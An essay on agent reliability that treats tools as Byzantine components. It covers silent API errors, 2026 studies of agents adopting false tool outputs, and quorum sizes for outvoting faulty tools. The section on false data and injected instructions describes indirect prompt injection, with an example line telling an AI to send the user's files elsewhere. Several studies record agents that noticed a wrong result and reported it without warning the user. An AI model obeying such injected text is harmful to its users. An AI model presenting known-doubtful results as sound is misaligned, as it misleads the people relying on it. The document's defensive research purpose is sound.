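# Treating tools as Byzantine components in the design of agent architectures

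## What does it mean to treat a tool as a Byzantine component?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, such as search engines, databases, code interpreters or other agents, and reading what they return. In distributed computing, a Byzantine component is one that may do anything when it fails, including returning a plausible but false answer. Treating a tool as a Byzantine component means assuming that some of the agent's tools will fail this way, and choosing how many tools to use and how to combine their answers so that the agent still reaches the right result. The methods come from fault-tolerant distributed computing, multi-version software, and the averaging of unreliable sensors. No single school has combined these three older fields for agents, and the relevant work is spread across their literatures and agent papers from 2025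 and 2026.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a simple case. An agent needs to know how many samples in a catalogue meet two conditions, so it sends the catalogue's API a request with two filters. The API's documentation gets the name of one filter slightly wrong, so the agent does too. The API does not recognise the name, ignores that filter, and counts every sample that meets the other condition. If 9 samples meet both conditions and 120 meet the other condition, the agent receives 120 in a well-formed reply with HTTP status 200, which indicates success.

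A result like this is a silent error: it is well formed, carries no error signal and is wrong, whether by accident or by intent. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs for such errors by sending them plausible mistakes, such as "organism=human" instead of "human[orgn]" to a biology database. For at least one wrong filter name, ten of the 15 returned the unfiltered count without a warning, and the worst of these counts was 691 times too large. Some services also cut a long list short without an error, or dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way.

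### The agent loop

The model in an agent can reach the catalogue only through the harness, the ordinary code around the model. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies arguments. The harness executes the call, waits for the result and adds it to the text that the model reads before its next step. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper on defending agents against malicious tools, represents one turn of this loop as a record ⟨d, x, y, τ⟩, which feeds into the agent's next state. Here d is the tool's metadata (its name, description and accepted arguments), x is the arguments the model chose, y is the output, and τ is the trajectory, meaning what the tool did to produce y. By default, though, τ stays on the machine where the tool runs, and the agent sees only y. In the catalogue case, y was the number 120, and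 τ would have shown the dropped filter.

When one developer writes both the agent and its tools, trusting d and y is fairly reasonable, since the developer can inspect τ. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, changed that arrangement (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In MCP, a host application runs one or more clients, which communicate with servers that supply the tools (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). A client requests a server's list of tools, the model picks one, and the client sends the call and passes the result back to the model. Third parties can run the servers, and many do. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of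 the trust boundary, because a tool's description and output now both come from someone other than the agent's developer.

The Model Context Protocol offers clients some protection, but little of it guards against false results. According to *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that governs tool calls, a server can mark a result as an error, which helps only if the server has noticed the error. A tool may also declare an output schema, which describes the form of its results. In the specification's example, a weather tool must return a number for temperature, text for conditions and a number for humidity, and the sample reply gives a temperature of 22.5 degrees. If the tool wrongly returned 2.25 degrees instead, the result would still match the schema. Clients should validate results before passing them to the model, but the schema is the only standard the specification defines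 for checking them. The specification is stricter about annotations, which are a server's hints about how a tool behaves. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Agent research has mostly made the same assumption. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that Toolformer, an early system that trained models to call APIs, treated the tool's response as a "faithful oracle" about what had happened in the world. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, criticize benchmarks for typically testing whether an agent picks the right tool and calls it correctly while assuming that the tool's output is reliable. The 14 models they tested carried plausible but false search results into their final answers 68 percent of the time on average.

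### From crash to Byzantine fault

Engineers rank faults by how much a failed component might do. The mildest is a crash fault, in which the component stops or reports an error and the caller can see it. A catalogue server has crashed in this sense if it refuses connections or answers every request with an error code.

An omission fault occurs when a component that otherwise works loses a message. Mansoor and colleagues give an example they call timeout after dispatch. The agent's request reaches the server, and the server may carry it out, but the response does not reach the agent before the time limit, so the agent cannot tell whether the server acted on the request.

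A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way. It may, for instance, keep answering promptly and in the right format while the content is wrong. The catalogue with the ignored filter is one example. A practitioner's essay, tianpan.co's *The Fault You Never Inject*, lists others: an account balance three days out of date, a customer record with two fields swapped, 1290 in place of 1209, and an empty list instead of forty rows. Mansoor and colleagues add a compound operation that only partly takes effect although the API returns status 200. A Byzantine component may also crash or stay silent, so a design that copes with Byzantine faults also copes with these milder ones, but the reverse does not hold.

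Ordinary reliability engineering covers crashes and omissions. A timeout lets the harness act on a missing reply. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), note that a missing message can be detected only by its failure to arrive within some fixed time. The harness can then retry the request. Repeating a read, such as a catalogue query, takes only a little more time, but repeating a payment whose confirmation got lost may pay twice. A circuit breaker, code that stops calling a service after repeated failures, protects the rest of the system from a tool that stays down.

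None of these mechanisms reacts to a silent error, because the reply arrives on time with a success code. The harness could retry blindly, sending every call twice and keeping the second reply. Dip and colleagues found blind retries useful against faults that vanish after a call or two, but they don't help when the fault persists, as when an API does not recognize a filter's name. In their main tests, the faulty service returns the same wrong number on every call, so checking that number requires a different source.

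The word "Byzantine" describes a worst-case assumption about behaviour and implies nothing about motive, although it misleads people by suggesting a plot. Lamport and colleagues treat "random malfunction" and "malicious intelligence" as two cases of the same problem. A cache that returns last week's price and a hostile server that returns an invented one are both Byzantine. The designer does not need to know which kind of fault has occurred, because the guarantee must hold whatever the faulty tools return.

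The designer still assumes that at most f of n redundant tools are faulty at once. Whether faults are deliberate matters when choosing f, because accidents usually affect services that share nothing one at a time, while an attacker may corrupt several together. A stale database that all the tools read from may also make several faulty at once.

The agent in the opening case relied on the catalogue, its documentation and the network between them as a package, and the package returned a false count. The mistake arguably lay in the documentation, since the catalogue received a filter it did not know, but that distinction doesn't help the agent. Lamport and colleagues treat broken wires the same way. In their basic algorithm, the failure of a line between two processors looks just like the failure of one of the processors, so it counts towards the same limit on faults.

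A more serious objection is that preparing for the worst case takes a lot of resources, and most tool calls are fine. Lamport and colleagues concede the first point. They write that the only way to reduce the burden is to assume something about the kind of failure that may occur, and that people often assume a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". A harness that has only timeouts and retries relies on that assumption. The survey of 15 APIs is good evidence that the assumption is false for public research services, at least when the request contains a small mistake. The survey does not show how often agents make such mistakes in practice. An agent that suggests restaurants can probably tolerate an occasional wrong answer, but the assumption looks hard to defend for an agent that doses patients.

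### False data and injected instructions

A tool result can do harm by stating something false, like the count of 120, or by containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Redundancy helps only with the first problem. As an example of the second, a web page in a search result might include a line telling any AI that reads it to send the user's files to some address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because models receive tool results and the user's requests as text in the same context, and do not reliably distinguish data from commands. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a label for tools that interact with an open world of external entities, which is relevant to injection because it bears on what their output "might carry back". The label is itself an annotation, so an agent should rely on it only if it comes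 from a server the agent already trusts.

Extra tools help protect an agent against false results but can make it more vulnerable to injected instructions. If three tools return a count and one count is wrong, a voter (a rule or program that combines several results into one) can keep the count on which two agree. But an injected instruction may succeed if the model reads it even once. Suppose each tool independently has a one percent chance of returning a corrupted result. With three tools, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about 0.03 percent, so a majority vote cuts the risk of a false answer more than thirtyfold. The chance that at least one is corrupted is almost 3 percent, so if the corruption is an injected instruction and the model reads all three results, the extra tools roughly triple the risk.

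When the harness compares the tools' outputs as numbers, it can discard everything else before the model sees it, and a bare number has no room for an instruction. This protection against prompt injection comes more from the narrow format than from the number of tool copies. It disappears when the tools return prose for a model to compare, and injection then requires other defences, such as limits on what the agent may do after reading untrusted text.

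### Three older fields

Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how many copies of a component a system needs when some of them may fail arbitrarily. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) imagines generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. With ordinary unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so a system of n components can tolerate f arbitrary failures only if n > 3f. The central result was already in print by 1980, and Lamport writes in a note on the 1982 paper that the main reason for it was to give the problem its new name.

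Running several copies of a program doesn't protect against its design mistakes, because every copy contains them. Redundancy works better for hardware faults caused by wear, since chips of the same design wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are design mistakes, so Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, concludes that each version has to be built separately. The project that became N-version programming began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, under the name "redundant programming". Several teams write programs to one specification without talking to each other, where practical in different languages and with different algorithms, and a decision algorithm looks for a consensus among the outputs. The founding conjecture was that independent work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. Avizienis traces the idea to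 Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended that "separate and independent computers", by which he meant people, carry out the same calculation, preferably by different methods. For an agent, two search tools that query the same index are close to being two copies of one program.

Two working thermometers in one vessel rarely agree to the last decimal, and neither majority voting nor building components independently settles how to handle such small differences. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) addresses this problem for programs that control physical processes such as chemical reactions. The method represents each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working, so any two correct intervals must overlap. From n intervals, of which at most f are wrong, it computes a single interval that is certain to contain the true value. If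 the intervals shrink to points and the faulty sensors are in the minority, the result is the same as a majority vote. The sensors can be of different kinds. For example, a pressure gauge can replace a thermometer if the gas laws are used to convert pressure to temperature.

Marzullo also describes a class of sensors between those whose failures the program can detect and those that may fail in any way. Sensors in this class may report a wrong interval, but never an undetectably wide one. The same distinction applies to an agent's tools. A reply of "somewhere between zero and a million" can be true and still spoil an estimate almost as badly as a wrong number. A harness can reject such a reply if it specifies how precise the answer should be.

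### One reader, many tools

The agent's problem differs substantially from classical consensus because consensus requires a group to agree. All the loyal generals must adopt the same plan, but a traitor can send "attack" to one and "retreat" to another. For example, there may be one traitor among a commander and two lieutenants. If one lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander but the other lieutenant claims the order was "retreat", the first can't tell from the messages which of them is lying.

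When an agent has a single harness, one program sends all the queries and receives all the replies, so a tool can't create disagreement by telling different callers different things. The tools exchange no messages and don't have to agree with each other. Only the agent has to reach a decision, so it can manage with fewer tools than the Byzantine generals bound requires. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) briefly allows for this arrangement when it says that the users of a system's output may do the voting themselves.

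An agent's tools resemble the radars of a missile defence system more than its processors. Lamport and colleagues note that their algorithm makes all the processors use the same input but cannot make that input true. For an important input, they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars. Consensus becomes necessary again when several agents read the tools and must then act together, because a faulty agent can send different reports to different agents.

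The comparison with radars also reveals a problem that the generals do not have. Majority voting assumes that all working components produce the same output, and Lamport and colleagues observe that they do so only if they start from the same input. In their example, two processors read a clock just as it advances, and one gets the old time while the other gets the new, though neither is faulty. Tools that query different databases at different moments usually have this problem. Three price feeds read a second apart may return three different prices, and a voter that requires identical answers will then find no majority even though all three tools are working properly.

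## Do agents notice when a tool returns a wrong answer?

An agent would not need redundant tools if its model could detect false results by reading them. The model has some chance of doing so, because its training data often covers the subject, it can do simple arithmetic without a calculator, and other evidence in the task may contradict the result. If it caught most errors this way, one search engine and a model that checks its results would cost less to run than three search engines and a voter. In 2026, several research groups tested whether models catch such errors by replacing correct tool results with false ones and recording what the agents did next.

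### False results from three tools

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, published in September 2026, on 14 models: four versions of Qwen3, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 in two sizes, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, GPT-OSS in two sizes, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B. Most are small or inexpensive. Each model used a web search tool, an LLM sub-agent and a code executor in separate tasks.

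In the search task, the agents answered 418 factual questions and could search as often as they liked, using their own queries. Another model rewrote the search results to give a false answer chosen in advance. Some false answers were plausible because they had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the correct one. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Other false answers were taken from unrelated questions, such as "11", or invented, such as "Teslan Fengrave". The researchers removed the correct answer from every result, so an agent that searched again found the same false answer.

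The second task was to summarise three named documents. For each document, the agent could ask a sub-agent for a report, which contained five sentences and none of the original text. In the plausible condition, one main claim in the report was false. For example, the report on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, described a design based on convolution instead of attention.

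The code executor ran the agent's arithmetic correctly, but the researchers changed every number in the output before the agent saw it. Each output o became s·o·r^d, where r = 1 + p/100 and p set the size of the error. The exponent d was +1 to enlarge the number or −1 to shrink it, and s was +1 to keep its sign or −1 to flip it. For plausible errors, p was between 1 and 100, and the factor stayed the same for every call on a given problem.

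The study's adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent put the false content into its final answer. Agents call tools to learn things they don't know, so a high adoption rate doesn't prove that the agent trusted the tool too much. The override rate therefore counts adoption only on items that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The averages for plausible errors were as follows:

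| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| LLM sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Crude errors fooled the agents less often. The agents gave the unrelated search answer in 12.6 percent of runs and the invented one in 36.9 percent. In the arithmetic task, they adopted 56 percent of the plausible errors that kept the correct sign and 15 percent of those that reversed it. They adopted 13 percent of the errors in additions and 57 percent of those in logarithms, which are much harder to check without a calculator.

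A model's resistance to false results from one tool did not reliably predict its resistance to false results from another. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9 percent of the false calculations and 67.7 percent of the false search answers. Errors also compounded when a task needed two tools. On 54 problems that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models averaged over 98 percent accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 26 percent with the sub-agent and 20 percent with web search.

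Outdated training data explains only part of the agents' behaviour in the search task. A model whose training data ends in 2025 may be out of date on who is chancellor in April 2026, so it has good reason to accept what a search engine returns. But the override rate was 54 percent even for facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false results. The agents also saw no conflicting evidence, and a careful person might change their answer after reading several web pages that agree.

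The arithmetic errors are harder to excuse, because GPT-5.4 nano solved 94 percent of the problems unaided. On the problems it could solve, it still adopted the executor's plausible errors 60 percent of the time. When six of the models received the same wrong number in the prompt, as information from the user, their adoption rate fell from 40.2 to 1.8 percent. The two conditions also differed in whether a tool was available, so the source of the number may not be the only cause. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can accept a wrong number in one setting that it would reject in another.

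Stronger models did somewhat better when Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption ranged from 49 to 59 percent and override from 33 to 40 percent. With so few questions, the override rates are uncertain by at least 11 points in either direction. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem was confined to small models.

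Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the result looked wrong and then reported it anyway. In the arithmetic runs where the thinking version of Qwen3-235B adopted the false number, it mentioned a conflict in 96 percent, wrote down the correct value in 64 percent, and warned the user in 7 percent. The 96 percent probably overstates doubt a little, because the label also covered remarks about rounding and formatting, but writing down the correct value is stronger evidence that the model noticed the error. Across all models, warnings appeared in 4.2 percent of the final answers that contained false search results or calculations. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of the search runs where its answer contained a false result, the figure was 1.5 percent.

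### When honest evidence comes later

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at ICML 2026, reports much more favourable results. The researchers started with successful runs by ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. They replaced one tool result on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue from that point with unaltered tools. They did this 3,175 times, with six kinds of fault and three models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5 percent of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered 94 to 98 percent of the time and Llama 71 to 78 percent.

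The most important difference between the ICML study and Yang and colleagues' experiment is probably that the agent in the ICML study could learn the correct answer from its next tool call. In Yang and colleagues' search task, every later search repeated the false answer, and in their arithmetic task, every later calculation contained the same error.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) tested the effect of wrong tool results directly by keeping the agent, prompt and tools the same and changing only the results. It used HotpotQA and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with genuine results and 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence. When every result was plausible but wrong, it scored 9.5, which is worse than with no evidence. When only an early result was wrong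 and later calls could return genuine evidence, it scored 39.1, keeping about three-quarters of the tool's benefit. The older but larger GPT-4o also coped well with a single false result at the start, but its score fell from 65.8 to 2.8 when irrelevant paragraphs replaced the requested evidence throughout.

Other features of the ICML study favour recovery. It used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, so the honest tools were known to be sufficient. Some of its faults were missing or obviously irrelevant results, which the agents often noticed. It also scored the final answer, while an adoption rate counts only answers that repeat the specific falsehood. Its 87.5 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents in general recover from a bad result.

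Agents can recover from a wrong tool result without noticing it. In 54.8 percent of the judged runs, and nearly two-thirds of the correct ones, the agent reached the correct answer without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents usually didn't remark on evidence that was fluent but false. The user then gets the right answer, but the harness gets no sign that a tool is faulty and will keep calling it.

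In the ICML study, an agent could come across the honest evidence just by continuing with its task. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed in October that the situation is different when the agent has to go back and ask for that evidence. Its benchmark is built from nine e-commerce workflows, with tasks such as recommending products or suggesting topics for a live broadcast. In the paper's example of a silent error, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profile tool describes the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports".

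Each of the 167 cases in RITE gives the agent a recorded history of tool calls and lets it continue from there. The last result is correct, silently wrong or an explicit failure, and nothing else varies. RITE tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Hy3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and four Qwen models of the 3.5 and 3.6 generations. The models completed 72 to 83 percent of the tasks when the last result was correct and 28 to 40 percent when it was silently wrong, even though calling the same tool again would have returned correct data.

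Agents noticed the tool's error, meaning they pointed out a problem and acted on it, in 21 to 34 percent of runs. They queried the tool again in only 147 of at most 1,670 runs with a silent error (ten models on 167 cases). When agents noticed the error, they succeeded in 66 percent of the runs in which they repeated the query and 39 percent of those in which they did not. Some agents failed even after obtaining good data. One reconstructed the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period the question asked about and chose the wrong comment.

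Agents can also use a wrong answer when the evidence against it is in plain view. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on simulated customer service in October. In one set of cases, the flight booking tool gave a return date earlier than the outbound date in the same record. The agents used the impossible date in all 149 analysed runs. One line of ordinary code comparing the two dates would have caught the error every time.

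In another set of cases, the tool misreported which variant of a product a customer had ordered, and the agent could discover the error from the product catalogue. The agent adopted the false value in 15 of 25 runs where the contradiction was visible before it first relied on that value, and in 32 of 33 where the contradiction became visible only later. The timing depended partly on the agent's own choices, so the gap may reflect which agents look things up as well as the effect of the evidence. He and colleagues conclude that an adoption rate is hard to interpret without also knowing what contrary evidence the agent had seen, and when.

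This helps explain why published override rates vary so much. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that use tools to examine images, found 309 calls in which the tool was wrong and the agent's own previous answer was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 14 percent. That is far below the 56 percent for web search, possibly because the agent could still compare the tool's description with the image.

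### Errors that look like ordinary answers

Agents handle a tool's failure much better when the tool signals it. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, July 2026) tests two configurations of Gemini and one each of DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. Four of the fault types are execution faults: timeouts, API errors, refused permissions and changed field names. The agents passed an average of 92 percent of these scenarios, for example by reporting an error instead of inventing a value. In four other types, the tool returns data that is out of date, contradictory, off topic or empty. The agents passed an average of 48 percent of those scenarios.

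One scenario asks for the current population of India, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion together with its year. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, and the other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Adding automatic retries to Llama, the weakest of the five, raised its pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but its pass rate for stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whatever the researchers added. The exact percentages don't mean much, because each fault had only ten scenarios and the researchers wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves. Mazumder and Lia treat their findings as a hypothesis.

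The RITE results show in more detail which silent errors agents notice. Agents noticed 34 percent of the errors that moved a number into a neighbouring range, 12 percent of those that replaced a category with a similar one, and 10 percent of those that made a category too broad or too narrow. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context. For example, the word "blockchain" looks suspicious only when one recalls that the user watches local football.

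In all these experiments the researchers injected the errors, so the results can't show whether real tools make errors of this kind. The survey by Dip and colleagues described earlier is evidence that they do, and so is an audit by Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026). It covered 15 biological and medical resources that agents can reach through ToolUniverse, which connects models to scientific tools. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An AI system read the documentation for likely faults and wrote test questions. The researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, including 52 that arose in the resource's API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent.

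The most common problem was missing data, followed by faults in searching, filtering and ranking. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows the probability that a peptide destroys red blood cells, but its API omits that field. An agent that queries the API therefore sees no sign of a safety problem. Singh and colleagues report that their agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as an unavailable API, but often did not disclose silent ones, such as a truncated list. They picked tools whose documentation already suggested a fault, so 91 in 198 is not an estimate of how often tools fail in general. Their results do show that many real errors are omissions, which are hard for a model to catch by checking whether the data it receives is plausible.

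### Attempts to make models more sceptical

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six of their models. One was to compare each result with the model's own knowledge, another was to check a suspicious result with a different query or calculation, and the third was to disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows how often, on average, the models adopted plausible errors.

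| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

When search results were correct, the instruction to compare lowered average accuracy from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Nearly all of that loss came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent because it began treating correct results as unreliable too. The instruction to verify left average accuracy almost unchanged, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Its effect was also uneven, however. It roughly halved the rate at which GPT-5.4 nano adopted false calculations, from 60 to 31 percent, but did not reduce the rate at which the model adopted false search results.

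These figures may understate the value of verification. The instruction was to look for an independent source, but every search in this experiment returned the same falsehood. RITE is a fairer test because the clean data was available. It told Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to consider whether to check it before using it. All three models noticed more errors, and GLM-5.2 repeated the original query more than three times as often. The gains in completed tasks were modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no gain.

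A tool's provider could label how reliable its results are, instead of relying on the model to suspect the false ones. Yang and colleagues attached such labels to the false search results and told six models to take them into account. A label of low reliability reduced adoption of the false results from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect. The improvement was small even though a "low" label on a false result is about as much help as a label can give. In practice, the provider would first have to know which results were unreliable.

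Fine-tuning three open models on a few hundred examples did not help much either. The most consistent method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same false result to favour the one that resists it. Its largest effect was on Qwen3-30B, where adoption of false results fell from 83.1 to 78.4 percent, but accuracy when the tool returned correct results also fell by 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful runs made it adopt false results more often. Larger training runs might do better.

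A model can accept a tool's false output even when its internal activations contain information about the error. Yang and colleagues studied cases in which a model had accepted a code executor's output, and trained a simple classifier on the model's activations just after it had read that output. The classifier separated false outputs from correct ones almost perfectly in all three models tested, with AUROC between 0.993 and 1.000. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

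The researchers then tried to make the models use it through activation steering, adding the average difference between the two kinds of activation while the model wrote. Mild steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58 to 45 percent on 100 test problems and raised its accuracy on them from 23 to 29 percent. Steering four times as strong reduced adoption to 3 percent, but accuracy when the tool's output was correct fell from 100 to 10 percent. In GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B, accuracy did not improve comparably when adoption fell.

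### The model as a detector

A detector of faulty tools has to flag most false results, accept most true ones, and change what the agent does next. The models tested in 2026 did not flag enough false results or reliably change course when they did, and pushing them to flag more sometimes made them flag more true results too. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason to expect this trade-off. It finds that tool evidence corrects weak beliefs and overwrites strong, correct ones through the same process. On this account, the harm is concentrated where the model's own answer has more support than the tool's result is likely to have, and the paper proposes shielding the model's answer in those cases.

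That remedy makes sense for arithmetic a model can do unaided, but it helps less with the questions that most need a tool. In Yang and colleagues' search test, adoption rose from 60 percent for facts that never change to 77 percent for facts that change fast. With the sub-agent, it was 24 percent for papers published before the models' training ended and 55 percent for papers published afterwards. A model is least able to spot a false result where it knows least, and this lack of knowledge is usually why the agent called the tool. Stronger models will know more and may check more often, but no model can know today's share price or a customer's current address without looking it up.

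A separate detector might use the information that the model does not use. The classifier on activations is promising, but Yang and colleagues tested it on only one tool with one kind of error, and a harness can read activations only if it runs the model itself. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried a cruder method that needs only text. They used features of the first tool call, such as how many words the question and the result shared, to predict whether a run would fail. For Qwen2.5-7B the AUROC was 0.80, falling to 0.75 when all the false results were plausible. That is better than guessing, but too weak to be the only basis for discarding results.

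The model's suspicion is therefore a useful trigger for further checks, but its lack of suspicion is poor evidence that a result is true. RITE also suggests that an outside check could help by making errors explicit. When the faulty result was an explicit failure instead of a plausible value, the same agents completed 51 to 56 percent of the tasks, an average of 21 points more than with silent errors in matched cases. A harness can make errors explicit by sending the query to two unrelated tools and returning an error when they disagree. This needs no judgement from the model, but it leaves the agent without an answer, and finding out which tool was right requires more than two tools.

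## How many tools are needed to outvote the ones that lie?

Suppose an agent has to look up the list price of a camera, which is $400. It can call n price-lookup tools, of which at most f are faulty. How many tools it needs depends on whether it only wants to detect a false price or must obtain the true one, and on whether it can wait for every tool to reply. Suppose also that honest tools all return exactly $400, and that faulty tools may do whatever causes the most trouble, including all returning the same false price. (Honest tools that return different values need other rules for combining them.) A tool "lies" whenever its answer is false, even if nobody intended it.

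### Detecting a false price

If at most f tools are faulty, an agent can detect a false price by querying f + 1 of them. If they all return the same price, that price is true, because at least one of the tools is honest. If the prices differ, at least one tool is faulty. With only f tools, all of them might be faulty and return the same false price.

For f = 1, the agent needs two tools. If both return $400, it can use that price. If one returns $400 and the other $350, one of them is wrong, but the agent can't determine which.

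If the agent relies on detection alone, a single faulty tool can stop it from ever getting a price by returning a wrong one each time. In computer science terms, this design has safety, because it never accepts a false result, but lacks liveness, because it may never produce a result.

### Outvoting a false price

To get the true price anyway, the agent needs 2f + 1 tools, provided it can wait for all of them. It accepts a price once f + 1 tools have returned it. The faulty tools are too few to get a false price accepted by themselves. At least f + 1 tools work correctly, so the agent always receives enough matching replies to accept the true price. With f = 1 and three tools, if the replies are $400, $350 and $400, the agent correctly accepts $400, whichever tool is faulty.

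The harness often needs only some of the replies. With three tools, it can call two, accept the price if both return the same one, and call the third only if they differ.

With one tool fewer, the vote can fail. For f = 2 the agent needs five tools, but suppose it has four, which return $400, $400, $350 and $350. The first two may be honest and the last two faulty, or the reverse. The replies are identical in both cases, so a rule that correctly chooses $400 in the first case wrongly chooses it in the second. A more sophisticated rule can't do better without information besides the replies. A tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the tool listed first, only determines which of the two cases the agent gets wrong.

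A vote can also fail because the designer set f too low. If two of three tools wrongly return $350, perhaps because both read the same stale database, the harness accepts $350 by two votes to one. It can't detect the error from the replies, because two correct tools and one faulty one could have returned the same values.

### When some tools do not reply

Faulty tools may also stay silent. If an agent waits for all n tools to reply, one silent tool can block it forever, so it may have to decide after n − f replies. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that the f missing tools might be honest but slow, in which case all f faulty tools may be among those that replied. That leaves n − 2f honest replies against f false ones. The honest replies win only if n − 2f > f, which raises the required n to at least 3f + 1.

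For f = 1, the agent needs four tools and decides after three replies. In the worst case the missing tool is honest, and the replies are $400, $400 and $350, which still give the right answer. With three tools it would have to decide after two replies, and these might be $400 and $350.

The fourth tool is necessary only if the agent has a deadline that an honest tool might miss. Without a deadline, three tools are enough, as long as the honest ones always reply eventually. The agent waits until two prices match, which happens by the time both honest tools have replied, but it can't know how long that will take. If up to f tools may lie and up to s honest tools may miss the deadline, the agent needs 2f + s + 1 tools. This gives 2f + 1 when s is zero and 3f + 1 when s equals f. With one possible liar and two honest tools that might miss the deadline because of bad connections, the agent would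 need five tools.

*Small Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin) describes a similar trade-off for servers that store data. If the network is reliable and the reader can treat a server as failed after a timeout, 2f + 1 servers are enough. But a server may have missed the latest update, so the reader sometimes has to wait for more than the first few replies, and one faulty server can delay every read until the timeout. With 3f + 1 servers, reads wait only for the fastest ones. The paper includes a protocol that can be set anywhere between these two, depending on how many faulty servers the designer wants to tolerate without slow reads.

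### Signed results

An agent needs fewer tools if it can verify a result by itself. Suppose the camera's manufacturer publishes the price with a digital signature, and the tools only pass it on. The harness checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. A faulty tool can't produce a valid signature for $350, so the harness discards that reply, and one correct reply is enough however many false ones arrive. For f = 1, the agent needs two tools if both reply, or three if it has to decide after only two have replied.

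The first valid reply may still be out of date, because last month's price also has a valid signature. Martin and colleagues therefore attach a timestamp to each value. The reader collects replies from enough servers, discards those it can't verify, and takes the newest of the rest. A signature shows only who published the price, so if the manufacturer signs the wrong price, every honest tool will pass it on.

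The table gives the counts, with the number for f = 1 in brackets.

| Aim | Every tool replies | Agent decides after n − f replies |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a false result | f + 1 (2) | 2f + 1 (3) |
| Outvote false results | 2f + 1 (3) | 3f + 1 (4) |
| Obtain a current signed result | f + 1 (2) | 2f + 1 (3) |

### How often the vote goes wrong

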